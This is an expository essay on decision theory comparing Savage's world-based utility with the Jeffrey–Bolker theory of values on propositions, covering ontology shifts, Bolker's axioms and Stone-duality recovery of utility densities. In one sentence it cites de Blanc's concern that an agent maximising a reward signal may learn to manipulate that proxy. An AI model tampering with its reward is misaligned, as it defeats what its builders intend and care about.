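# Specifying an agent's values over propositions without underlying worlds

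## Values on worlds and values on propositions

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Theorists usually express beliefs as probabilities and wants as numbers. Most of them assign the numbers for wants to *worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be that settle every proposition as true or false. A *proposition* is anything that can be true or false and that combines with others by "and", "or" and "not", such as that it will rain tomorrow. On this account, the values of propositions derive from the values of worlds. The value of rain tomorrow is the average value of all the worlds in which it rains tomorrow, weighted by their probability.

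In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that assigns values directly to propositions, without first specifying a set of worlds. For example, it assigns values to rain and to rain with an umbrella, and requires those values to be consistent with each other. This may be only a difference in formalism, or it may matter a good deal to an agent whose picture of reality changes, because complete descriptions of the world are the first thing a new theory of the world changes.

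### Savage and Jeffrey

The best-known theory on the side of worlds comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lays it out, Savage keeps belief and desire apart. Probabilities attach to states, the features of the world that the agent does not control. Utilities attach to outcomes, the good or bad things that happen to it. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state: going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to no rain. The expected utility of an act *f* is then

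U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), summed over the states s.

This separation creates a problem because Savage needs outcomes to include everything relevant to their value, but also needs the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome must be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", not just "I drink lemonade". The agent must then rank a function that assigns this outcome to a state in which the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that compares the two theories, gives the more extreme example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent must rank that act too, however absurd she finds it.

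Jeffrey has only one kind of object. States, outcomes and acts are all propositions, and every proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability P and a *desirability* V. One rule ties the two together. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = V(A) · P(A given A or B) + V(B) · P(B given A or B).

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* motivates the rule with a picnic that might take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park, in that order of preference. News that it will be in Alder or Buckeye can't be better than news of Alder or worse than news of Buckeye. If Buckeye was already unlikely, the news is nearly as good as news of Alder. The rule uses conditional probabilities because otherwise every improbable proposition would have a value close to zero, even though being unlikely doesn't make a picnic spot undesirable.

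The rule does not require A and B to be worlds. Each can be divided into more specific propositions, which can be divided further. Jeffrey therefore does not need Savage's distinction between utility and expected utility, since every desirability is already an estimate that the agent could break down further. The agent's own acts are also propositions with probabilities. *Subjective Naturalism* counts this as an advantage for modelling an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less enthusiastic, and remarks that the agent seems to view its own options from a third-person perspective.

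### Four worlds, sixteen propositions

A small example from Schwarz shows how the two accounts are related. He imagines someone who cares only about whether she is in pain and whether other people admire her. The utilities below are his, but the probabilities are made up to give round numbers.

| World | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In pain, admired | 1 | 0.1 |
| Not in pain, admired | 5 | 0.4 |
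| In pain, not admired | −5 | 0.1 |
| Not in pain, not admired | 0 | 0.4 |

A proposition either includes or excludes each of the four worlds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds count as one proposition. The 16 include the impossible proposition, true in no world, and the trivial one, "in pain or not in pain", true in all of them. Together they form a *Boolean algebra*, a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not" and obeying the classical laws of logic. An *atom* of the algebra is a possible proposition that no other proposition splits into two possible parts. "In pain" is not an atom, because "admired" splits it into "in pain and admired" and "in pain and not admired". Both of those are atoms, because the propositions in this algebra concern only pain and admiration, and each atom already specifies both.

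Someone who starts from worlds calculates the value of being in pain as a probability-weighted average: (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × −5) / 0.2 = −2. The same method gives 2.5 for not being in pain and 1.6 for the trivial proposition, whose value is how well she expects things to go overall.

Now throw the table away and keep only the list of propositions, each with its probability and each except the impossible one with its desirability. The table can be rebuilt. Take any possible proposition. If it is not an atom, something splits it, and something may split the parts, but in a finite algebra the splitting has to stop, and it stops at atoms. Strip all of these atoms out of the proposition and nothing possible can remain, because a possible remainder would contain another atom. So every possible proposition is an "or" of atoms. The desirabilities of the atoms are the utilities in the table, and Jeffrey's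 rule, applied to the atoms, returns all the other desirabilities. Even the probabilities are mostly redundant. Schwarz derives from Jeffrey's rule that

P(A) = (V(A or not A) − V(not A)) / (V(A) − V(not A)),

which for pain gives (1.6 − 2.5) / (−2 − 2.5) = 0.2, as it should. The formula breaks down only where A and its negation are equally desirable.

In a finite algebra, then, the two accounts contain the same information but present it differently. Suppose the woman becomes 90 per cent confident that people in pain win admiration. This raises the desirability of pain from −2 to 0.4 but leaves all four utilities unchanged. Desirabilities depend on what an agent believes as well as what it wants, while the values of the atoms depend only on what it wants.

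All of this assumed that there are finitely many propositions. If there are instead infinitely many independent yes/no questions, and each proposition depends on only finitely many of them, then there are no atoms. Every possible proposition leaves some question open, so it can be split into two narrower possible propositions, one for each answer.

### When the picture of reality changes

An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts and propositions it uses to describe reality. A powerful agent's ontology will eventually change, and Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. An agent that describes the world using classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. It understands temperature as the motion of atoms (physical atoms, not the atoms of an algebra). The agent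 then adopts quantum physics. In the quantum description, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent's utility function takes arrangements of moving atoms as its input, so it is undefined for quantum states.

This is an *ontology shift*, which de Blanc calls an "ontological crisis" because the agent can't plan towards its goal until it has resolved the problem. One solution is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He proposes instead to translate the old utility function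 by mapping new states back onto old ones.

Values on propositions may survive a change of ontology. Suppose the agent assigns a desirability directly to "this region is at 20 degrees", without calculating it from the motion of anything. It can then keep that number in any ontology in which the proposition still makes sense. It will have new propositions to evaluate, but it won't have to start over.

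The hard part is determining whether the proposition still makes sense. Temperature is in one respect an easy example, because physicists who accept quantum mechanics still talk about it. But if "temperature" meant only the movement of atoms, an agent that gives up atoms also loses the proposition, and changing the formalism won't restore it.

### Reductive utility

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory partly for reasons of this kind. He sets it against a view that he calls *reductive utility*, which has three tenets:

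1. Worlds are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
2. A rational agent's preferences come from a utility function that assigns a real number to each world.
3. That function is computable.

The tenet about physics is that the world is made of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and that a set of logically independent statements about this stuff fixes everything else. If the agent's utility function takes worlds described in terms of quarks as input, and the agent values beauty or consciousness, then the function must include a way to detect beauty or consciousness from facts about quarks. The agent also can't remain unsure how good a world is once it knows all the facts in it, unless some of those facts are moral ones.

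A function on worlds is computable if a program can read a world as an infinite string of true-or-false answers and, for any given margin of error, halt with a number within that margin of the function's value. The argument for requiring computability is that an agent can hardly use a function it can't evaluate.

Probably few people explicitly hold all of these tenets. Demski concedes that he might be attacking a straw man, and he later described the opposition as "a false dichotomy for illustration". It is also possible to hold some of the tenets without the others. Savage's states need not be configurations of quarks, and a function on worlds need not be computable. One could also take a world to be a complete description in everyday vocabulary instead of physical terms. If an agent valued temperature in that vocabulary, learning quantum mechanics would be less likely to disrupt its values,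 and it would still have an ordinary utility function.

Demski's alternative starts from the agent rather than the universe. Beliefs and values attach to whatever the agent can think about, tables and chairs as much as quarks. "We need not assume there are 'worlds' at all", he writes. A world would just be a maximally specific event (another word for proposition), and no such event need exist. In a review posted with the essay, the reviewer agrees that ontology is a real problem but finds at best a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. According to the reviewer, a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove something useful about the result. That seems right, because the temperature case depends on whether a proposition survives a change of language, which Jeffrey's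 rule doesn't address.

### The button

Demski's main example is a version of what he calls the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it at least once is worth 10, regardless of when or how often, and never pressing it is worth −10. Waiting one more day therefore doesn't reduce the value, as long as the agent eventually presses the button.

A world can be written as an infinite string, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for each day it doesn't. The string 0001000… is worth 10, and the string of all zeros is worth −10. Reductive utility rules out these preferences because no program can confirm from finitely many digits that a 1 will never appear.

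An agent that values propositions can evaluate its prospects without reading an infinite string. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to pressing for the first time on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. At the outset its prospects are worth 0. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the value drops to about −3.3. After two such days, the probability is 4/5 and the value is −6. Pressing now is worth 10 at every stage, so this agent would press at once. The arithmetic would be much harder with less convenient probabilities.

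### Three questions about worlds

Demski's remark that we need not assume worlds answers one question, and it is easy to take it as an answer to two others.

A theory of value doesn't have to mention worlds. Jeffrey's rule refers only to propositions. Not much follows from this, however, because a list of propositions can contain worlds without mentioning them, as the list of sixteen propositions contained four.

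An algebra of propositions has worlds if there is a consistent way to settle every proposition at once. An algebra without atoms can meet this condition, although Demski's description of a world as a maximally specific event suggests otherwise. In the button example, consider the propositions that concern only finitely many days. None is an atom, because each leaves later days open, yet every infinite string of zeros and ones settles all of them. A world therefore need not be one of the propositions in the algebra, so the Jeffrey–Bolker assumption that every proposition splits further does not by itself rule out worlds.

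What counts as a world also depends on which logical constraints it must satisfy. If the algebra includes the proposition "the agent presses the button some day", a specification can make it true while making "presses on day 1", "presses on day 2" and so on for every day false. No contradiction can be derived from this specification in a finite number of steps. If it counts as a world, there are more worlds than strings.

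*Can anyone construct them?* A mathematician may prove that a complete specification exists without having a method for producing one. Or a world may be easy to describe but its value hard to compute. For example, a program that receives the string of zeros one day at a time never prints −10. Demski later said that his essay had combined separate points. One was that both beliefs and values can attach to events without worlds. He added that an uncomputable utility function looks strange as a function on worlds, but more natural as whatever lies behind a coherent set of expectations about events. That last point is about construction, and it assumes that a function on worlds lies behind the expectations, which an algebra with no worlds could not supply.

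## The Jeffrey–Bolker theory of value on propositions

Jeffrey's rule connects an agent's probabilities to its desirabilities, and Bolker derived both from the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent can tell which of any two propositions would be better news. If its comparisons obey a few axioms, then some probability and some assignment of desirabilities will reproduce them all and satisfy Jeffrey's rule. Bolker published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and presented the result as a foundation for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

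### The propositions that the agent ranks

The agent ranks every proposition in a Boolean algebra except the impossible one. The algebra must be *complete*, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any collection, even infinite, of mutually exclusive propositions. It must also be *atomless*, meaning that every possible proposition splits into two narrower possible ones.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, motivates the absence of atoms with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. A swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely drowning is. In an atomless algebra, propositions can always be subdivided further in this way, so no proposition has a value independent of the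 agent's beliefs. Broome grants that complete possible worlds could serve as outcomes with fixed values, but an atomless algebra can't contain a proposition that is true in only one world.

If an agent is unsure about a number between 0 and 1, propositions correspond to regions of the interval, such as "the number is below 0.2". Two regions count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero. The proposition that the number is exactly 0.5 is therefore the impossible proposition, and any region of positive length splits into two smaller regions of positive length. Broome builds his counterexamples to a theorem about social preferences on this algebra, and remarks that "unfortunately no simpler one exists".

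The example starts from points, but they are not worlds of the algebra. "At most 0.5" and "less than 0.5" are the same proposition, yet the number 0.5 satisfies the first description and not the second. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, a 1981 review of theories of this kind, Fishburn writes that "no real harm is done" by picturing Bolker's propositions as sets of states. This is true for calculating expected values, but the picture is misleading about worlds because no complete specification can respect all the infinite "or"s of this algebra.

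### A worked example

Suppose the agent assigns each part of the interval a probability equal to its length. Let A be the proposition that the number is below 0.2, B that it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and C that it is above 0.5. Every part of A has desirability 10, every part of B 0, and every part of C −4.

A third useful quantity, v, is probability multiplied by desirability. It adds up over exclusive propositions, as probability does, but it can be negative. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *signed measure*. The desirability of any proposition is its v divided by its probability, P.

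| Proposition | P | v | Desirability v/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B or C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.8 | −2 | −2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | −4 |

The desirability of "A or B" is (2 + 0) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 4. It is closer to B's desirability than to A's because B is more probable.

### The axioms and the theorem

Bolker's theorem runs in the other direction. It starts from the ranking, without the numbers, and assumes that the ranking obeys four axioms:

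1. *Ordering.* The agent can compare any two propositions, and its comparisons are transitive.
2. *Averaging.* Let A and B be exclusive. If the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
3. *Impartiality.* Let A, B and C be mutually exclusive, with the agent indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If it is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then it is also indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that excludes both A and B.
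4. *Continuity.* Suppose that a sequence of ever weaker propositions has A as its "or", or that a sequence of ever stronger ones has A as its "and". If the agent ranks A strictly between X and Y, then from some point on it ranks every member of the sequence strictly between X and Y.

Fishburn adds that the agent must prefer at least one proposition to another. Under these conditions, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when v(A)/P(A) is at least v(B)/P(B).

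Ordering makes it possible to represent preferences with a single scale of numbers. Averaging plays the part that the independence axiom plays in most versions of expected utility theory, but it is much weaker. Under independence, the agent can mix prospects in any proportions. It may have to consider a gamble that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads, although no coin toss controls the weather. As Broome points out, the Jeffrey–Bolker theory combines prospects only with "or", and each keeps the probability the agent already gives it.

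Averaging also rules out possible propositions with probability zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as good as A, but averaging requires it to fall strictly between A and B. Bolker replied that the agent can leave such propositions out of the algebra. Broome accepts this for one person but notes that when several people rank the same algebra, they must all agree about what has probability zero. In a 1978 version that Fishburn describes, Jeffrey readmitted propositions of probability zero and gave them all the same desirability as the trivial proposition. This ranks them without expressing any view about how good they would be.

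Impartiality is the least intuitive of the axioms. It supports a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. In the example, we can divide B into B₁ with probability 0.1 and B₂ with probability 0.2, both with desirability 0. Then "A or B₁" has desirability 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7, while "A or B₂" has only 2/0.4 = 5, because the more probable piece dilutes A more. Equally probable pieces would dilute A equally. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the agent uses, so two pieces that dilute A equally must also dilute any other such proposition C equally.

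Broome objects that this justification is circular. The test works only if the value of a disjunction is a probability-weighted average, which is part of what the axioms were supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's fourth postulate has the same defect. Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by offering the same pair of prizes on each, and assumes the choice of prizes doesn't matter. So the circularity is a reason to doubt that the axioms justify maximising expected utility, but not a reason to prefer Savage's theory.

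### How the proof uses the axioms

Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, returned to the proof more than thirty years later. He defines a function that he names after Jeffrey. For a number x and a proposition A, it is

J(x, A) = x · P(A) − v(A),

or equivalently P(A) times the amount by which A's desirability falls short of x. In the example, with x = 4, the function is −1.2 for A and 1.2 for B. The surplus of A cancels the shortfall of B, and the function is zero for "A or B", whose desirability is exactly 4.

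This definition uses P and v, which have not yet been constructed at this stage of the proof, but two properties of the function can be stated without them. For each fixed x, the function's value on a disjunction of mutually exclusive propositions is the sum of its values on each. For each fixed proposition, the function increases with x and is zero at exactly one value of x, which is the proposition's desirability. Bolker proves that any ranking that satisfies averaging and some continuity assumptions comes from a function with these two properties.

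That isn't yet enough for expected utility. Each x has its own signed measure, and the measures for different values of x might be largely unrelated. The weights that balance A against B at desirability 4 might not be the weights that balance other propositions at desirability 0. The next step, which Bolker calls the heart of the proof, shows that impartiality holds exactly when all of these measures are combinations of just two. P and v can then serve as the two, and a single set of probabilities works at every level of desirability. Bolker leaves open whether there might be a useful decision theory with three basic measures instead.

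Because the algebra has no atoms, it has enough propositions for precise comparisons. This follows from Lyapunov's theorem, which Broome uses throughout his proofs. Applied to P and v, the theorem implies that we can divide any proposition into pieces with any relative probabilities, each as desirable as the whole. We can therefore divide B into three pieces and "A or C" into seven, so that all ten have probability 0.1 and desirability 0. Using the test that impartiality justifies, we can tell from the agent's ranking alone that the ten pieces are equally probable, so B has probability 0.3.

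### Why continuity gives countable additivity

A probability is *finitely additive* if the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever they are exclusive. It is *countably additive* if the same holds for an infinite sequence of exclusive propositions. Savage's theory yields only finite additivity. Fishburn lists countable additivity of both P and v as part of Bolker's result, although Broome writes out their additivity for only two propositions at a time.

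Fishburn is right, and continuity is the reason. Let D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on be ever stronger propositions such that nothing possible implies them all. In the button example, Dₙ could be "the agent presses the button for the first time after day n". Countable additivity holds if P(Dₙ) always shrinks to zero in such cases. Drop the early members of the sequence if necessary, and choose propositions E and F that exclude all the rest and differ in desirability, neither of them at the very top or bottom of the ranking. As n grows, "E or Dₙ" narrows to E, so by continuity its desirability approaches V(E). Jeffrey's rule gives

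V(E or Dₙ) − V(E) = P(Dₙ) · (V(Dₙ) − V(E)) / P(E or Dₙ).

Therefore P(Dₙ) · (V(Dₙ) − V(E)) approaches zero. The same holds with F in place of E. Subtracting one from the other shows that P(Dₙ) · (V(E) − V(F)) approaches zero. Since V(E) and V(F) differ, P(Dₙ) must approach zero, and so must v(Dₙ).

An agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms therefore can't be certain that it will press the button some day if its probabilities for first pressing it on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on add up to only 0.6. The theory without worlds is more demanding here than Savage's, which allows such probabilities. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, report that Savage thought countable additivity was a sophisticated mathematical idea that a rational agent might not grasp.

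### What the ranking leaves open

The desirabilities determine the probabilities, by the formula that Schwarz derives from Jeffrey's rule, but the ranking doesn't determine the desirabilities. In the example, suppose A, B and C had probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and desirabilities 6.67, 0 and −5 instead of 10, 0 and −4. "A or B" would then have desirability 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33 instead of 4, and "B or C" would have −2/0.7 ≈ −2.86 instead of −2.5. The order of the seven propositions in the table would stay the same, and so would the order of all the other regions of the interval.

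The new numbers come from the old ones by a simple recipe: divide each desirability by 1 + 0.05 × desirability, and multiply the probability by the same factor. For A the factor is 1.5, for B it is 1 and for C it is 0.8. Bolker's uniqueness theorem covers all such recipes. Two pairs of probability and desirability represent the same preferences exactly when numbers a, b, c and d link them as follows:

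V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)  and  P′ = (cV + d) · P.

Mathematicians call the formula for V′ a *fractional linear transformation*. The numbers a, b, c and d must satisfy ad − bc > 0, so that better propositions still have higher values. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and cV + d must be positive for every possible proposition, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. In the example, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 1.

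Since desirabilities in the example run from −4 to 10, c can be any number strictly between −0.1 and 0.25, and the probability of A can be anything between 0 and 0.7. With c = 0.15, A has probability 0.5 and C has probability 0.2, although C was originally more probable. So even the agent's complete preferences over the infinite algebra do not determine which of the two it considers more likely. Only B's probability stays at 0.3, because B is exactly as desirable as the trivial proposition.

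The freedom disappears if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Suppose that C had a small part with probability 0.01 and desirability −30. With c = 0.05, the factor for that part would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which would give it a negative probability. Arbitrarily low desirabilities rule out every positive c in this way, and arbitrarily high ones rule out every negative c. P is then unique, and the agent's desirabilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as temperatures are.

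It is hard to say which agents have preferences that are unbounded both above and below. Such agents can't have a best or a worst proposition, but Broome notes that this is also true of some agents with bounded preferences. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for unboundedness, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque". Unboundedness in only one direction doesn't mean much, because a suitable transformation can always remove it.

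Savage's theory determines probabilities uniquely because it uses more preferences as evidence, including preferences between gambles that the agent may consider causally impossible. Broome found that this difference matters for a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever all its members prefer, then society's utility is a sum of individual utilities. Broome found counterexamples to this result in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, although he had expected it to be easier to prove there because the theory offers more utility functions to choose from. His own proof assumes that everyone's preferences are unbounded and that there are prospects as bad for one person as nuclear war that leave everyone else indifferent. He suspects that outside the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, Harsanyi's result depends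 on asking people to rank impossible gambles.

### Algebras with atoms

Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that distinguishes only finitely many propositions, because a finite algebra always has atoms. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite ranking to have a probability and desirabilities that obey Jeffrey's rule. The main condition, projectivity, concerns sums of products, each of which multiplies two differences in desirability and weights the result by probabilities. If such a sum is zero and no product except the last can be negative, then the last can't be positive. Fishburn judged that this condition has "little intuitive appeal" but illuminates the mathematics.

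The representation also becomes far less unique. Suppose the agent in the example ranks only the seven propositions in the table and never considers their parts. If v stays at 2, 0 and −2, A, B and C can have any positive probabilities that add up to 1 without changing the ranking. For instance, probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 give A a desirability of 40 and C a desirability of −40. Even B's probability is no longer fixed, because the agent doesn't rank the ten pieces needed to measure it.

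*Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* also treats infinite algebras in general, but its numbers come from an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitely small quantities. Jeffrey's rule thus applies much more widely than Bolker's axioms. The atomless algebra mainly makes it possible to recover numbers from preferences, and someone willing to write down P and V directly can apply the rule to any algebra.

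### Agents inside the world they describe

The 2025 essay on subjective naturalism bases its case for the theory on two requirements. *Richness* means that the model contains every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about its own choices and beliefs. *Austerity* means that the model leaves out whatever the agent considers impossible.

According to the essay, Savage's theory meets neither requirement. "I will pick up the pen" is an act, not a set of states, so the agent can't assign it a probability. The agent must also rank absurd acts, such as one that leads to war if it rains. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory meets the first requirement because it treats acts as propositions. It meets the second because an agent that rules out some connection between rain and war has no such proposition to rank.

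The case for preferring Jeffrey–Bolker to Savage on grounds of austerity is weaker than it looks. Savage does assume that every outcome is available in every state, which commits him to some strange acts. In Gaifman and Liu's example of a traveller whose flight may be cancelled, there must be an act that has the traveller arriving by plane, or something equally good, even if the flight is cancelled. But Gaifman and Liu also show how to avoid much of this. If the agent only needs to evaluate acts with finitely many outcomes, it is enough to have two acts of different value that are constant, meaning that each has the same outcome in every state. They also remove Savage's requirement that events be closed under countable unions. Bolker's theorem still needs a complete algebra of propositions that can be divided without end. Such an algebra may contain nothing that the agent thinks impossible,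 but it contains a great many propositions that no agent could formulate.

Fishburn noticed a difficulty that richness creates. Suppose an agent can travel by train or by bus, and prefers the train. By averaging, it ranks "train" above "train or bus", so it must think that if it takes one of the two, it might take the bus. But taking the train is entirely up to the agent, so it seems to have no reason to give the bus any probability. Fishburn doesn't find this incoherent, but his main reason for preferring Savage's theory is the difficulty of separating choices from everything else. The essay also gives one author's view that the theory needs some addition to represent how an agent comes to see itself as in control of something.

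The best-known objection concerns choices that are evidence for good outcomes without causing them. In Broome's example, you and your twin each choose between acting nice and acting nasty. If both act nice, each gets 5; if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. You care only about yourself, but you know that you and your twin think alike, and you are 90 per cent sure that she will do whatever you do. Acting nice then has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet you get more by acting nasty whatever she does, and most people conclude that acting nasty is the rational choice.

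The objection applies to the rule "choose the act with the highest desirability". The essay on subjective naturalism separates that rule from the framework and points out that a causal decision theorist can use the same algebra with a different rule. Broome similarly separates deciding from valuing. He takes desirability to measure how good it would be for a proposition to be true. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably act nice too.

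## Recovering worlds from propositions by Stone duality

Averaging a utility function on worlds gives the desirabilities of propositions. In the discussion of his essay, Demski wrote that he had heard of a way to convert the values of propositions back into a utility function. It supposedly required ultrafilters, but he had not found the construction or met anyone who could explain it.

A few standard theorems, starting with one that Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s, make the conversion from propositions to worlds possible. It works for any Boolean algebra of propositions, with or without atoms, as long as the agent's desirabilities are bounded. However, the result is slightly less than a utility function on worlds.

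### Worlds as ultrafilters

An *ultrafilter* is a set that contains exactly one of each proposition in the algebra and its negation, and does so consistently. If it contains A and B, it also contains "A and B" and everything that A implies, and it never contains the impossible proposition. The example of pain and admiration has four ultrafilters, one for each atom. The one for "in pain and admired" consists of the eight propositions that this atom implies. An algebra generated by infinitely many independent yes/no questions has no atoms, but every infinite string of answers still gives an ultrafilter, consisting of the propositions that are true under those answers.

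The propositions might also be the sentences of a formal language, with logically equivalent sentences counted as one. *A Model Theory Approach to Structural Limits* (2013) uses this algebra as an example. Each ultrafilter on the algebra is a complete, consistent theory. Two universes that differ only in ways the agent's language can't express count as the same recovered world.

Let W(A) be the set of ultrafilters that contain A. Then W(A or B) is the union of W(A) and W(B), W(A and B) is their intersection, and W(not A) is everything outside W(A). Different propositions also have different sets. If A and B differ, then either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is possible. Every possible proposition belongs to some ultrafilter, so some ultrafilter contains one of A and B but not the other. The principle behind this step guarantees that such an ultrafilter exists but gives no way to construct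 it. Every Boolean algebra therefore has the same structure as some algebra of sets of worlds, which is Stone's theorem.

The *Stone space* is the set of all ultrafilters, with the sets W(A) as its basic regions. Its most useful property is *compactness*, which means that if infinitely many regions W(A₁), W(A₂), … cover the space, then finitely many of them already do. Suppose no finite number did. Then "not A₁ and not A₂ and … and not Aₙ" would be possible for every n. The negations would therefore be consistent together, and some ultrafilter would contain all of them. That ultrafilter would lie outside every region, contradicting the assumption that the regions cover the space.

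### From desirabilities to a utility density

If the agent's probabilities are finitely additive, then assigning each region W(A) the probability P(A) gives a function that is countably additive on the regions. This is because, if W(A) is the union of infinitely many regions that don't overlap, finitely many of them already cover it by compactness. The others must be empty, so the infinite sum reduces to a finite one. A standard extension theorem then gives exactly one countably additive measure, P\*, on all the sets that countable operations can build from the regions. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata, 2025) sets out this argument. Even an agent whose beliefs about propositions are only finitely additive, as Savage allows, therefore has countably additive beliefs about ultrafilters.

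The quantity v, which is probability multiplied by desirability, can be negative, so extending it requires an extra condition. *Convergence of measures after adding a real* (2021) states that a signed, finitely additive function extends uniquely to the Stone space if its total variation is bounded, meaning that |v(A₁)| + … + |v(Aₙ)| stays below one fixed limit for every finite list of mutually exclusive propositions. This condition holds if every desirability lies between −M and M, because then |v(A)| is at most M · P(A), and the sum is at most M.

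The extension v\* obeys the same inequality. Neither M · P + v nor M · P − v is ever negative on propositions, so their extensions aren't negative either. It follows that v\* is zero on every set of worlds that has probability zero. This is the condition that the Radon–Nikodym theorem requires. The theorem then gives a function u on worlds, with values between −M and M, such that for every possible proposition A with positive probability

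V(A) = (1 / P(A)) · ∫ u dP\*, integrated over W(A).

The desirability of A is thus the average of u over the worlds in which A is true. The function u is the agent's *utility density*.

For an algebra with countably many propositions, there is a more intuitive way to find u. Suppose the agent learns the answers to its yes/no questions one at a time. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of what it has learned so far always equals the expected desirability after the next answer. A bounded sequence with this property is a bounded *martingale*, which converges with probability 1. Its limit is u, the utility of the world that the answers describe ever more fully.

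### Worlds without a determinate utility

The Radon–Nikodym theorem determines u only up to sets of probability zero. If we change u on such a set, every average stays the same, and so does every desirability.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The agent gets 10 if the first head comes on an even-numbered toss and −10 if it comes on an odd-numbered one. Before any toss, the probability of an odd-numbered first head is 2/3, so the agent's prospects are worth about −3.3. After one tail they are worth +3.3, after two tails −3.3 again, and they keep alternating with each further tail. These values have no limit that could serve as the utility of the world in which every toss comes up tails. The agent's desirabilities don't determine that utility in any other way either, because the world has probability zero and any number would be consistent with them.

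In Bolker's atomless algebra, every world has probability zero. For any n, we can divide the trivial proposition into n equally probable pieces. A world is an ultrafilter, so it contains exactly one of these pieces, and its probability is at most 1/n for every n. The agent's desirabilities determine the average utility of every proposition but not the utility of any single world. If a world has positive probability, by contrast, its utility is its share of v\* divided by its probability.

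A defender of worlds can reply that nothing is missing, because no choice depends on how we fill in u on a set of probability zero. That seems right as long as the agent's probabilities change only by conditioning on propositions it considers possible, since conditioning never gives positive probability to a set that had none. But this reverses the order of explanation in reductive utility, because the averages now come first and the numbers on worlds are partly conventional.

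Cardona and colleagues illustrate another problem with very large algebras, using the algebra of all subsets of an infinite set. If an agent is certain of every proposition in an ultrafilter that contains no finite set, P\* leaves the probability of the corresponding world undefined, rather than 1 as one would expect. This is because countable operations on regions can't isolate a single ultrafilter in so large an algebra. The world gets probability 1 only when the measure is extended further, to a larger family of sets. The problem doesn't arise if there are only countably many propositions.

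### A press on no day

The button example shows what these ultrafilters can look like. Let Fₙ be the proposition that the agent first presses the button on day n, and let E be the proposition that it presses the button some day. In the algebra these propositions generate, each Fₙ is an atom, because nothing in the algebra concerns later presses. The negation of E, "never", is also an atom. Every other possible proposition in the algebra is a disjunction of finitely many atoms or the negation of such a disjunction.

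There is one ultrafilter for each day, one for "never", and one for the earlier specification in which the agent presses the button, but on no day. This last ultrafilter contains E and the negation of every Fₙ, and no finite number of its members contradict each other. An ultrafilter only has to respect finite combinations, and this one doesn't respect the infinite "or" of F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on. The algebra still treats E as that infinite "or", in the sense that E is the strongest proposition in the algebra that every Fₙ implies.

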